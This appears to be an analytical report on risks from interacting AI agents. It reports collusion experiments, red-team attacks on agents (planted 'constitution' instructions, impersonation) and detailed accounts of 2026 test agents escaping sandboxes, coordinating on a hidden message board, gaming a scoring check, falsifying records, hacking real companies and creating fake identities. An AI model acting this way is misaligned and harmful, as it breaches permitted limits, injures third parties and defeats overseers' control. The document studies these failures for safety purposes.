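The difference came from how agents responded to their past interactions. After one success, an agent nearly always repeated its letter, and after one failure it nearly always switched. After two failures, agents favored M. An agent that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third interaction, 56% of choices were M. Agents then met partners who chose M more often and succeeded with it more often, so M's lead grew until the whole group used it.

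A tester could have found this bias by giving a single agent the right invented history, but there are many histories to try. An agent's last five interactions can take 4<sup>5</sup>, or 1,024, different forms with two letters, and 100<sup>5</sup>, or ten billion, with ten letters. Running the group is an efficient way to find the histories that matter.

Ashery and colleagues also tested how many agents it takes to overturn an established convention. They planted agents that always used the other letter and added more until the group switched. The share needed ranged from 2% (a single agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Groups of Llama 3.1 that started with the weaker letter abandoned it without any planted agents. Similar experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%.

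A group's preference for M over Q is harmless. The agents were also identical copies that met at random, and their instructions rewarded matching. The experiment supports the claim of surprise, because an agent that looks unbiased at first can belong to a biased group. It does not show that the same process would produce a harmful bias, such as one about gender or race. Ashery and colleagues leave that question for later work.

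### High prices without an agreement

The harm is easier to see in markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. It could leave notes for itself but could communicate with its rival only through prices. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit.

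Each product cost 1 to make. If a firm charges p and its rival charges r, the firm sells this many units:

100 × e<sup>4(2 − p)</sup> / (e<sup>4(2 − p)</sup> + e<sup>4(2 − r)</sup> + 1)

If both firms care only about the current period, each charges 1.47 and earns about 22. A single owner of both firms would charge 1.92 and earn about 34 from each. Competing firms have a reason to undercut that price, since a firm that charges 1.60 while its rival stays at 1.92 earns about 41 and leaves the rival with 17. But if the rival retaliates and both prices fall to 1.47, the firm that cut its price first gains about 7 once and then loses about 12 in every later period, compared with what it would have earned had both stayed at 1.92. Two firms that expect retaliation can therefore keep prices high without making an agreement.

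The agents kept prices above the competitive level, but how far above depended on a sentence or two in their instructions. The researchers ran each version of the instructions 21 times. When they told the agents that lower prices usually lead to more sales, the average price was about 1.69. When they instead warned the agents against actions that "undermine profitability", prices were even higher and total profits came close to a monopolist's.

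High prices alone don't prove collusion, because an agent that was bad at pricing could also charge too much. In some runs, prices went above the monopoly price, which a cartel maximizing its profits would avoid. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 partly to address this objection, since it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor.

To test for a cause, they also rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and resumed the simulation. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that worries about retaliation can raise prices. However, only 239 of some 88,000 sentences in the agents' original plans mentioned price wars, so those worries are probably only part of the explanation.

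The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the highest prices. The average price was 1.79. Prices also stayed high when demand changed randomly, when products differed in quality, and when the paired agents had different instructions.

The wording of the instructions mattered even more in auctions. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same to both. When their instructions said that lower bids bring higher profits to a winner, they often bid well below the item's value, and each made an average profit of 11.5% of that value. When the instructions said that higher bids are more likely to win, the average profit fell to 0.6%. Agents don't always collude, but a business owner could accidentally encourage collusion with an ordinary instruction. Asking the model about this beforehand would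 be of little use, because ChatGPT told the researchers that it would not help a seller collude.

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models with memories, acting as firms, divided up markets among themselves, again without communicating directly. It also cites a 2026 study of online shopping in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. Agents that can send each other messages may collude openly, as language models did in a 2026 Andon Labs experiment cited by Fish and colleagues.

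Monitoring the messages might not be enough to prevent this. In a study that Hammond and colleagues report, GPT-4 hid a message from an equally capable overseer, and got it to the intended recipient, in 26% of attempts. The researchers had told it to do this, so the figure measures ability, not how often agents would choose to hide messages.

The best evidence from outside the laboratory concerns simpler software. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing programs in 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed, and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. The stations could have switched the programs off, but that would not have undone the higher prices customers had already paid. A driver who sees two similar prices also cannot tell whether competition or collusion produced them, so this kind of harm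 can spread for a long time before anyone notices.

### Agents with email and real computers

Games and simulated markets leave out most of what agents do at work. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run commands and rewrite their own instructions. Four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make them misbehave.

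Some of the problems arose when agents talked to each other. A researcher asked two agents, Ash and Flux, to reply to each other's messages and add a follow-up question each time. They continued for at least nine days, invented a joint project and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. That is roughly the length of a short novel, so the cost was small, but nobody had told the agents when to stop.

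In another conversation, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly so the two could compare code. Ash correctly described the mistake but didn't intervene. Flux realized its mistake after about six minutes. A test in which an agent talks to one person at a time would be unlikely to reveal this kind of confusion.

In the most serious group failure, a researcher who was not Ash's owner persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could edit the document, and later added special days on which agents had to behave in certain ways. On one of these days, Ash tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. Without being asked, Ash sent the link to another agent,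 Jarvis, which gave the researcher a possible way to control Jarvis too.

False information could also spread quickly. After the two weeks ended, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner and told Ash that a fictional person was threatening violence. Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts, and several of them asked the researcher about it within minutes.

The two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, gave a small example of how copies can share errors. A researcher emailed both of them, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the story had been true. Each then treated the other's agreement as further confirmation, and one called it "good redundancy".

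But copies don't always act alike. When a researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. They later read summaries of each other's work. Without being asked by any person to discuss the request, Doug warned Mira that it was part of an attempt to find out how their computers were set up, and Mira agreed to be more careful. In the checker example, this would correspond to one copy catching a fault that another missed.

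Doug also taught Mira how to download research papers, and they worked around differences between their computers. Useful knowledge and harmful instructions can spread in the same way, so isolating agents would prevent some failures but also keep them from correcting some of each other's mistakes.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to find weaknesses and did not try to estimate how often they occur. People started most of the agents' actions, often to cause trouble, and the software was new and unreliable. The agents rarely pursued long projects on their own, even when told to. They also resisted some attacks. One agent refused to broadcast instructions that would have made other agents reveal their identifiers and spread false information. The study therefore gives good evidence that these failures are possible with real tools, but little evidence that they would spread widely without an attacker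 or that an owner could not stop them.

### Observed failures and untested scenarios

Lists of multi-agent risks often mix risks found in experiments with imagined ones. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), of the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, identified risks by reviewing earlier work and by writing two detailed scenarios, one about an electricity grid with many AI agents and the other about social welfare. The table separates the risks researchers have observed from those that come from these scenarios.

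| Risk | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback between pricing or trading programs | Observed in real markets, with simpler software | The Amazon textbook, and probably the 2010 flash crash |
| Collusion on prices | Observed in experiments, and probably in real markets with simpler software | Fish and colleagues; German petrol stations |
| Incompatible habits | Observed in an experiment | Driving simulation by Hammond and colleagues |
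| Overuse of shared resources | Observed in simulations | GovSim |
| Military escalation | Observed in simulations | Eight simulated countries |
| Collective bias | Observed in an experiment, with harmless letters | Ashery and colleagues |
| Harmful instructions passed between agents | Observed with real tools, after an attack | Shapira and colleagues |
| Errors shared by copies | Observed in one small case, with no measured rate | Doug and Mira |
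| Herding by agents that trade electricity | Scenario | Darius and colleagues |
| Chaotic electricity markets | Scenario | Darius and colleagues |
| Unplanned communication between agents in a power grid | Scenario | Darius and colleagues |
| Unplanned social scoring of people who receive welfare | Scenario | Darius and colleagues |

The scenarios have some basis. Herding in an electricity market would resemble what trading programs have done in financial markets, and Doug's warning to Mira was a judgement about a person that one agent passed to another. But the scenarios show only how a harm might happen. Darius and colleagues describe their work as exploratory and say research on these risks is just beginning.

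The experiments have limits. The largest group had 200 agents, playing a game with letters, whereas an incident at OpenAI in 2026 involved 1,200 agents. Most experiments used copies of one model, while a real market would contain several models, older software and people who complain or take their business elsewhere. These differences could make failures more or less likely. For example, customers might leave a shop that charges too much, but they can't if every shop uses the same pricing agent.

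Many of the models are also old now. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination, such as driving agents failing to agree on which side to pull over, to become less common as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where the agents' goals are part of the problem. More capable pricing agents, for example, may find it easier to keep prices high.

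## Incident reports from AI testing in 2026

The agents in those experiments worked in games, simulated markets or a small set of machines that researchers were trying to disrupt. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, reported that agents they were testing had acted against real companies and people without being told to.

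All of these agents were being tested on their hacking skills. Developers run such tests to learn how a model could help a criminal before deciding who may use it and with what safeguards. To measure the model's full ability, testers normally switch off the filters that block hacking in public products. An agent in such a test therefore has a reason to break into computers and fewer safeguards than a customer's agent.

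### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest case involved ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI gave each agent its own sandbox with no direct internet access, but the agents shared an internal server from which they could fetch ordinary software packages.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents began to communicate through that server during training, two months before the attack. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this the next day and added their own. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the server, partly by using information in the notes.

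OpenAI's staff or monitoring tools noticed something wrong on four occasions.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | A team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no action at this stage |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were probing the research network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
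| July 5 | After the server failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity connected with the server | Began stopping the tests within six hours and put containment measures in place on July 20 |

By June 27, the responders had worked out that agents were using the server as an improvised message board. Eight days later, the leaders in charge of incident response still had not grasped that the board existed or why it mattered. Repairs on July 5 and 6 fixed specific weaknesses in the server, but agents were back on the internet by 12:06 a.m. on July 8.

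The rebuild had erased the old messages, but the model behind most of the agents kept what it had learned. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when agents could use the board, and a later review found that the training had sometimes rewarded this kind of unofficial collaboration.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with Redwood Research to reconstruct what happened next. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help on the rebuilt server late on July 8. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had joined in and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

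On July 10, one of the agents found working login details for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Early the next day, it found a way to extract private information from the company's servers. Hundreds of other agents joined the attack within hours, bringing the total to about 700. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took login details and some private data, and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own products or its customers' data.

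Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI wrote to the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had obtained any OpenAI data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were the intruders until July 20.

### Why the agents joined in

The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to get past a check for cheating that OpenAI had not set up. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), Redwood's summary of the findings, reports that the agents had worked out within four hours how to produce the right flag for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would examine their records and fail any agent that had cheated. Because there was no such check, they could simply have handed in the flags.

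The agents looked for information about the scoring system, and some thought Hugging Face might have it. METR had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the scoring system and 89 in solutions to tasks or records of other attempts.

Agents also organised themselves more than the investigators expected. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. It had others recruit agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets to run experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own chances of passing. One agent with a large budget left was reluctant to end its run for the group's benefit, but eventually wrote "Sacrifice rational."

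Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but continued anyway. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched about 1,300 records and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

Ethical objections occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and a third refused because this would be "social engineering", meaning manipulating people to get access. The agent that refused appears to be the one that had found the way into Hugging Face.

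### What the investigators could check

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They and the company agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI added. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine. The investigation did not cover the events in training, the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own systems, the quality of the safeguards or OpenAI's handling of the incident.

The main evidence for the missed warnings is therefore OpenAI's own account. That account is more believable because it embarrasses the company, but no outsider has checked whether there were other warnings.

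OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. METR says that nothing important was removed except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

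The investigators had to push for complete records. OpenAI first gave them records for about 285 agents, which turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. It later supplied records for about 1,200 agents, including some the investigators already had. As a final check, they picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 of them to the exact action that sent them. They concluded that the records covered a little over 90% of agents' activity on the board.

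Many of the records ran to millions of tokens each, so nobody could have read them all in six days. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read them, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and although the investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, they could not rule it out.

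The count of 1,200 agents on the board is fairly reliable because it came from a simple text search. The count of 700 attackers and the descriptions of agents' motives are less certain because they depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement. At least 96 records were also unreliable because agents had falsified parts of them while trying out ways to fool the scoring system. All the falsifications investigators found were small and obvious tests.

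### Three Claude models that reached real companies

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to search its own tests for incidents. Anthropic began the search on July 23, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and had found three incidents by July 24. They involved six of 141,006 evaluation runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

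An outside partner, Irregular, built the test environments. Anthropic told each model in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the two companies had misunderstood each other, and the machines were connected to the internet. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

In the first incident, the test's fictional company had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its simulated target, so it attacked the real company instead. It obtained login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. The model eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it did not stop in any of them. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

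In a single run, Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and published it in PyPI, a public library of code. It needed an email address to open an account, and to get that address it first tried to obtain a phone number and money to pay for it. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model collected the company's login details and used them to get further into its systems.

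Early in that run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. It never reconsidered, even when strangers' machines began to install the package.

The third model, which was unreleased and used for research, failed to reach its target, then scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the application was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

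Anthropic found it encouraging that its newest model was the one that stopped, but warned that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. The models faced different scenarios and clues. Opus 4.7 also had four chances to stop, while the other two had one each.

In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found another set of runs that had had internet access. In one of them, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system, a case the first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. Software scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

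### Fake identities in a British government test

AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet to measure what a capable attacker could do with the same models. It gave seven models hacking challenges in simulated networks, over 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, all between July 25 and July 28.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment.

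An agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for using the accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. As at OpenAI, agents in separate runs began to cooperate through what one had left for others.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on the morning of July 28. It stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. It has found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people's vigilance.

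### Why the rates cannot be pooled

Unsanctioned behaviour occurred in 6 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, and in 10 of AISI's 122, or about 1 in 12. It therefore appears roughly 1,900 times as common at AISI. We can learn very little about either organisation's tests from the combined rate of 16 in 141,128, or about 1 in 8,800.

Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, while AISI counted actions outside the limits of the test that targeted real people or organisations, including failed attempts. AISI's most serious case would probably not have counted under Anthropic's definition, because the maintainer refused.

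The runs also differed in internet access. All of AISI's agents had it, whereas Anthropic searched runs in which it thought a model could have obtained access and has not said how many had a working connection. If only 1,000 did, the rate among those would be 1 in 167. The fourth incident came from outside the 141,006 runs, so Anthropic had not at first identified all the relevant runs.

The wider search of 481 million transcripts doesn't provide a better denominator, because many of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking tests. Using it would give a rate of about one incident in 120 million transcripts. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents, though The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* could give the impression that the scan found them.

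The overall rate also depends on which models were tested. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of AISI's runs and 17 of the 19 actions. The other two actions came from a single GPT-5.6 Sol run, so the other nine of the ten runs with actions must have been Mythos 5 runs. That is about one in five of Mythos 5's runs, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none in 44 for the other five models combined. By the rule of three, none in 44 is still consistent with a rate of up to about 7%.

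AISI's ten runs were not independent either, because some agents used what others had left for them. At OpenAI, the agents depended on one another so heavily that a rate per agent means almost nothing. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents but has not published the exact number. If it started 30,000, 2.3% of them attacked Hugging Face. But among 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Without the first few agents' discoveries, the number of attackers could have been close to zero.

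### From onset to detection

The delays are easier to compare than the rates, although each organisation's clock starts from a different kind of event.

| Case | First known activity | When the organisation noticed | Delay | How it found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, message board | May 12 | About May 26 | 2 weeks | Staff saw an agent using it |
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days | An alert about its own systems, then contact with Hugging Face |
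| Anthropic, first three incidents | April onwards | July 24 | About 3 months for the earliest | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months | Collecting records for METR |
| AISI | July 25 | July 28 | Up to 3 days | A security alert about outgoing data |

OpenAI's main problem was a slow response. Its staff saw the message board after two weeks, but another 54 days passed before the alert that led the company to stop the tests for good. Even after that alert, on July 19, about five and a half hours passed before the first attempts to stop the tests. During those hours, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets in OpenAI's systems and took control of an underlying machine.

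Anthropic acted within a day once it started looking, but it started long after the runs had ended. Two of the three companies involved in the first incidents had not noticed anything either, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third when it published its account. Hugging Face, by contrast, cut off its attackers after about two days, a week before OpenAI knew who they were.

These delays probably understate the problem, because they can only be measured for incidents that someone has found. Anthropic might still not know about its incidents if OpenAI had kept quiet. Searches don't always find incidents, though. METR (2026) said in an August update on its security that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

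Detection should also get faster, since all three organisations have announced closer monitoring. OpenAI says its new system, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans. But OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, and it had not permanently stopped the agents after earlier alerts in June and July.

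### Four explanations for the agents' behaviour

Anthropic at first mainly blamed the misconfiguration. In July it called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. The models had been told that nothing they could reach was real, and their assignment was to break into things. Anthropic also found no sign that any of them was pursuing its own goal.

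This explains how the models reached real companies, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after it recognised that a company was real. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that by September, Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5's recklessness. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the same model caused most of the trouble at AISI, where the internet access was deliberate.

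Mythos 5 did real damage after mistaking real systems for part of a test, which complicates the problem of models that recognise tests. Training models to be suspicious of their surroundings could make this mistake more common. AISI has been unable to establish how far its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

The most reassuring explanation for the public is that the models attacked systems outside the task because safeguards were missing. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its commercial products, the models' tendency to make such attacks fell more than a hundredfold in preliminary experiments. A second model that reviews risky actions in OpenAI's coding product would also have flagged most of the dangerous steps.

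Even a hundredfold reduction would leave seven of 700 attackers, and a single agent found both the login details and the first way into Hugging Face. However, so few agents might never have built a working message board. The bigger limitation is that safeguards on public products do not cover models used inside a company. OpenAI's research tests ran without those safeguards, and its earlier monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on internal coding work.

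Impossible tasks clearly played a part. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks are 22% of the total but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks cannot be done in the intended way.

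Some of the agents that misbehaved at AISI had faulty instructions that led them to believe they could not succeed within the rules, but others had everything they needed. Impossible tasks are also common outside laboratories. The agent that left the first note in May was only missing a file, and office workers will every day ask agents to use files that are missing.

The remaining explanation is misaligned persistence, which means the models had learned to keep going by whatever means worked. OpenAI largely accepts this explanation for its own case, although it calls the incident an outlier that required several unusual conditions at once. Its review found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during training because they were sometimes rewarded. Agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to reason.

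These findings partly resemble the reward hacking experiments, in which models that learned to cheat went on to misbehave in other ways. However, OpenAI's agents rarely tried to deceive people, though they tried hard to deceive the automatic scoring system. A model that acted only to raise its own score would also not have ended its run to help others. OpenAI suspects that this cooperation came from training in which agents were supposed to work together.

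The four explanations mostly complement each other. Poor isolation or deliberate access let the agents reach real targets, impossible tasks gave many of them a reason to look, and missing safeguards left them free to act. The difference between Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's newer research model suggests that what the agents did next depended on the model. To measure each cause's contribution, researchers would have to change one cause at a time and rerun the same tests. OpenAI has done this for the safeguards, but none of the three has published such a comparison for the other causes.

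### What the cases mean for surprise, spread and irreversibility

None of these incidents followed from a public release. The main model at OpenAI was never meant for sale, and only a few of the company's staff used it. The agents built on public models ran in settings unavailable to customers. AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

The cases support the claim of surprise. Safety tests meant to reveal dangerous behaviour before a release instead produced it, and the testers overlooked it. The January incident comes closest to the claim as stated. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real system during testing, and Anthropic found out in August, when the finished model that Doug and Mira ran on was already in public use. Nobody has shown that the finished model would do the same.

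Researchers had long known that models exploit flaws in scoring and that agents can pass on one another's mistakes, so the behaviour was only partly surprising. But OpenAI did not expect agents in separate sandboxes to find one another and organise, and testing them one at a time would not have revealed this.

The incidents are weaker evidence that harm can spread widely. Behaviour spread very quickly from agent to agent, but the harm reached only a handful of organisations and, in the case of the malicious package, 15 systems. A fault in a popular chatbot could affect millions of people. The long delays suggest that wider harm could also have gone unnoticed for weeks, particularly if the victims had no security team like Hugging Face's.

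There is little evidence of irreversible harm. Hugging Face replaced stolen login details, PyPI removed the malicious package, and AISI and the code-hosting company GitHub cleaned up what the agents had left on the site. Stopping a research model is also far less disruptive than withdrawing a product on which hospitals and businesses depend. The main uncertainty is the private data from Hugging Face, because agents copied some of it to public pages where strangers could have downloaded it.

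Even so, OpenAI had trouble shutting down a model that had never left the company's computers. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work with the main model's family. Six days later, it found another version still running.

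## Harms found after release to the public

A fault in a released product can reach far more people than an escaped test agent can. Such faults have appeared in chatbots, trading systems and the agents people use at work. In the best-documented cases, somebody noticed the fault within hours or days, and the harm that was hardest to reverse mostly fell on one person or company at a time.

### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

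In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version began to flatter people, a fault researchers call sycophancy. Users reported that it praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), acknowledges that the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

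The April update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, so those tests did not reveal the problem.

The tests of the finished update did not catch the problem either. The model did well on OpenAI's standard question sets, and the small group of users who tried it before release liked it. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, though its published rules for model behaviour discourage it and its staff had discussed the risk for a while. Some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released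 the update because the trial users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The trial was a poor check because it measured whether people liked the answers, and flattery makes people like them more. A trial ten times as large would probably have given the same wrong result, with greater statistical confidence.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, users' complaints and its own monitoring had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night, about three days after the release began, it reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. The full fix therefore came about five days after the release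 began.

OpenAI's first account of the fault, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. If each had opened it on just one random day that week, about 140 million would have used the faulty version on the Saturday and Sunday alone.

People noticed the flattery sooner than one might expect for a fault that many users enjoy, because it was so heavy that they made fun of it. A milder version would probably have lasted longer. Correcting the fault was also easier than OpenAI's later retirement of GPT-4o itself. But restoring the old version could not reverse any decisions that people had already made with the model's encouragement, and OpenAI did not estimate in either of its accounts how many people had made them.

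OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat personality and reliability problems as reasons to block a release. It also acknowledged that its tests "won't catch everything".

### Grok's antisemitic posts

About ten weeks later, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting antisemitic messages on the social network X, where it replies to users in public. It praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to the software around the model at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The company said the update had accidentally brought back old instructions.

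xAI then experimented with the instructions to find out which ones mattered. Willison (2025) quotes the lines it identified. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human". Matching a post's tone is harmless when the post is polite, but under a bigoted post it invites more bigotry.

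A test of the model alone could not have caught this, because the update changed its instructions, not its weights. Musk also put some of the blame on the model. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reports his July 12 complaint that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through its system prompt but there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model. Both explanations can be true, since instructions can only bring out what a model is able to produce. But training a new model takes months, while deleting a few lines of instructions takes minutes.

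xAI noticed the posts on the morning of July 8. The faulty update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m., so even if the company noticed at noon, it took three hours to switch Grok's replies off. This was much faster than OpenAI's correction, probably because anyone could see the posts. Public replies also spread further than private chats. A single ChatGPT conversation usually has one reader, while thousands of people may see a reply on X or a screenshot of it. The number of users who spoke to Grok that day would therefore be a poor guide to how many people its posts reached.

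### The flash crash of 2010

Both chatbot faults began with a change to one product. The best-documented public harm from automated systems acting on each other came earlier and involved much simpler programs. On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within half an hour. Staff of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

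At 2:32 p.m., when investors were already nervous, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began trading them among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

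Each program was following its own rule correctly, but all this trading raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. Suppose it sells 1,000 contracts in one minute, and traders resell each of them 20 times. That produces a volume of 21,000, and 9% of that is 1,890, so the program nearly doubles its sales in the next minute.

The futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds at 2:45:28, and futures prices steadied and then rose. Many shares kept falling for a few minutes because other automated traders had withdrawn, and some sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m., but anyone who had sold at half the 2:40 price had to bear the loss.

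Economists have disputed how much of the crash that one sale explains. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, alleging that his fake orders had contributed to the crash. On either account, the harm emerged from interaction and spread through a whole market in minutes. The market recovered quickly, partly because the exchange had a brake that responded to falling prices, whatever their cause.

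### Moltbook and OpenClaw

In late January 2026, AI agents on Moltbook, a new discussion forum meant only for agents, briefly seemed to have started something equally hard to control. Most of them ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a model act for its owner and activates it at regular intervals. Within days, agents appeared to be claiming consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and declaring humanity obsolete.

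Such posts are hard to interpret because the site had an ordinary security fault. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that the whole database was open to strangers. The forum's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, and anyone could post as an agent with a simple command. The founder had AI write all the site's code, which lacked a standard rule restricting access to the data. Moltbook closed the gaps about three hours after Wiz first contacted it. Until then, an attacker could have edited existing posts to plant instructions for thousands of agents to read.

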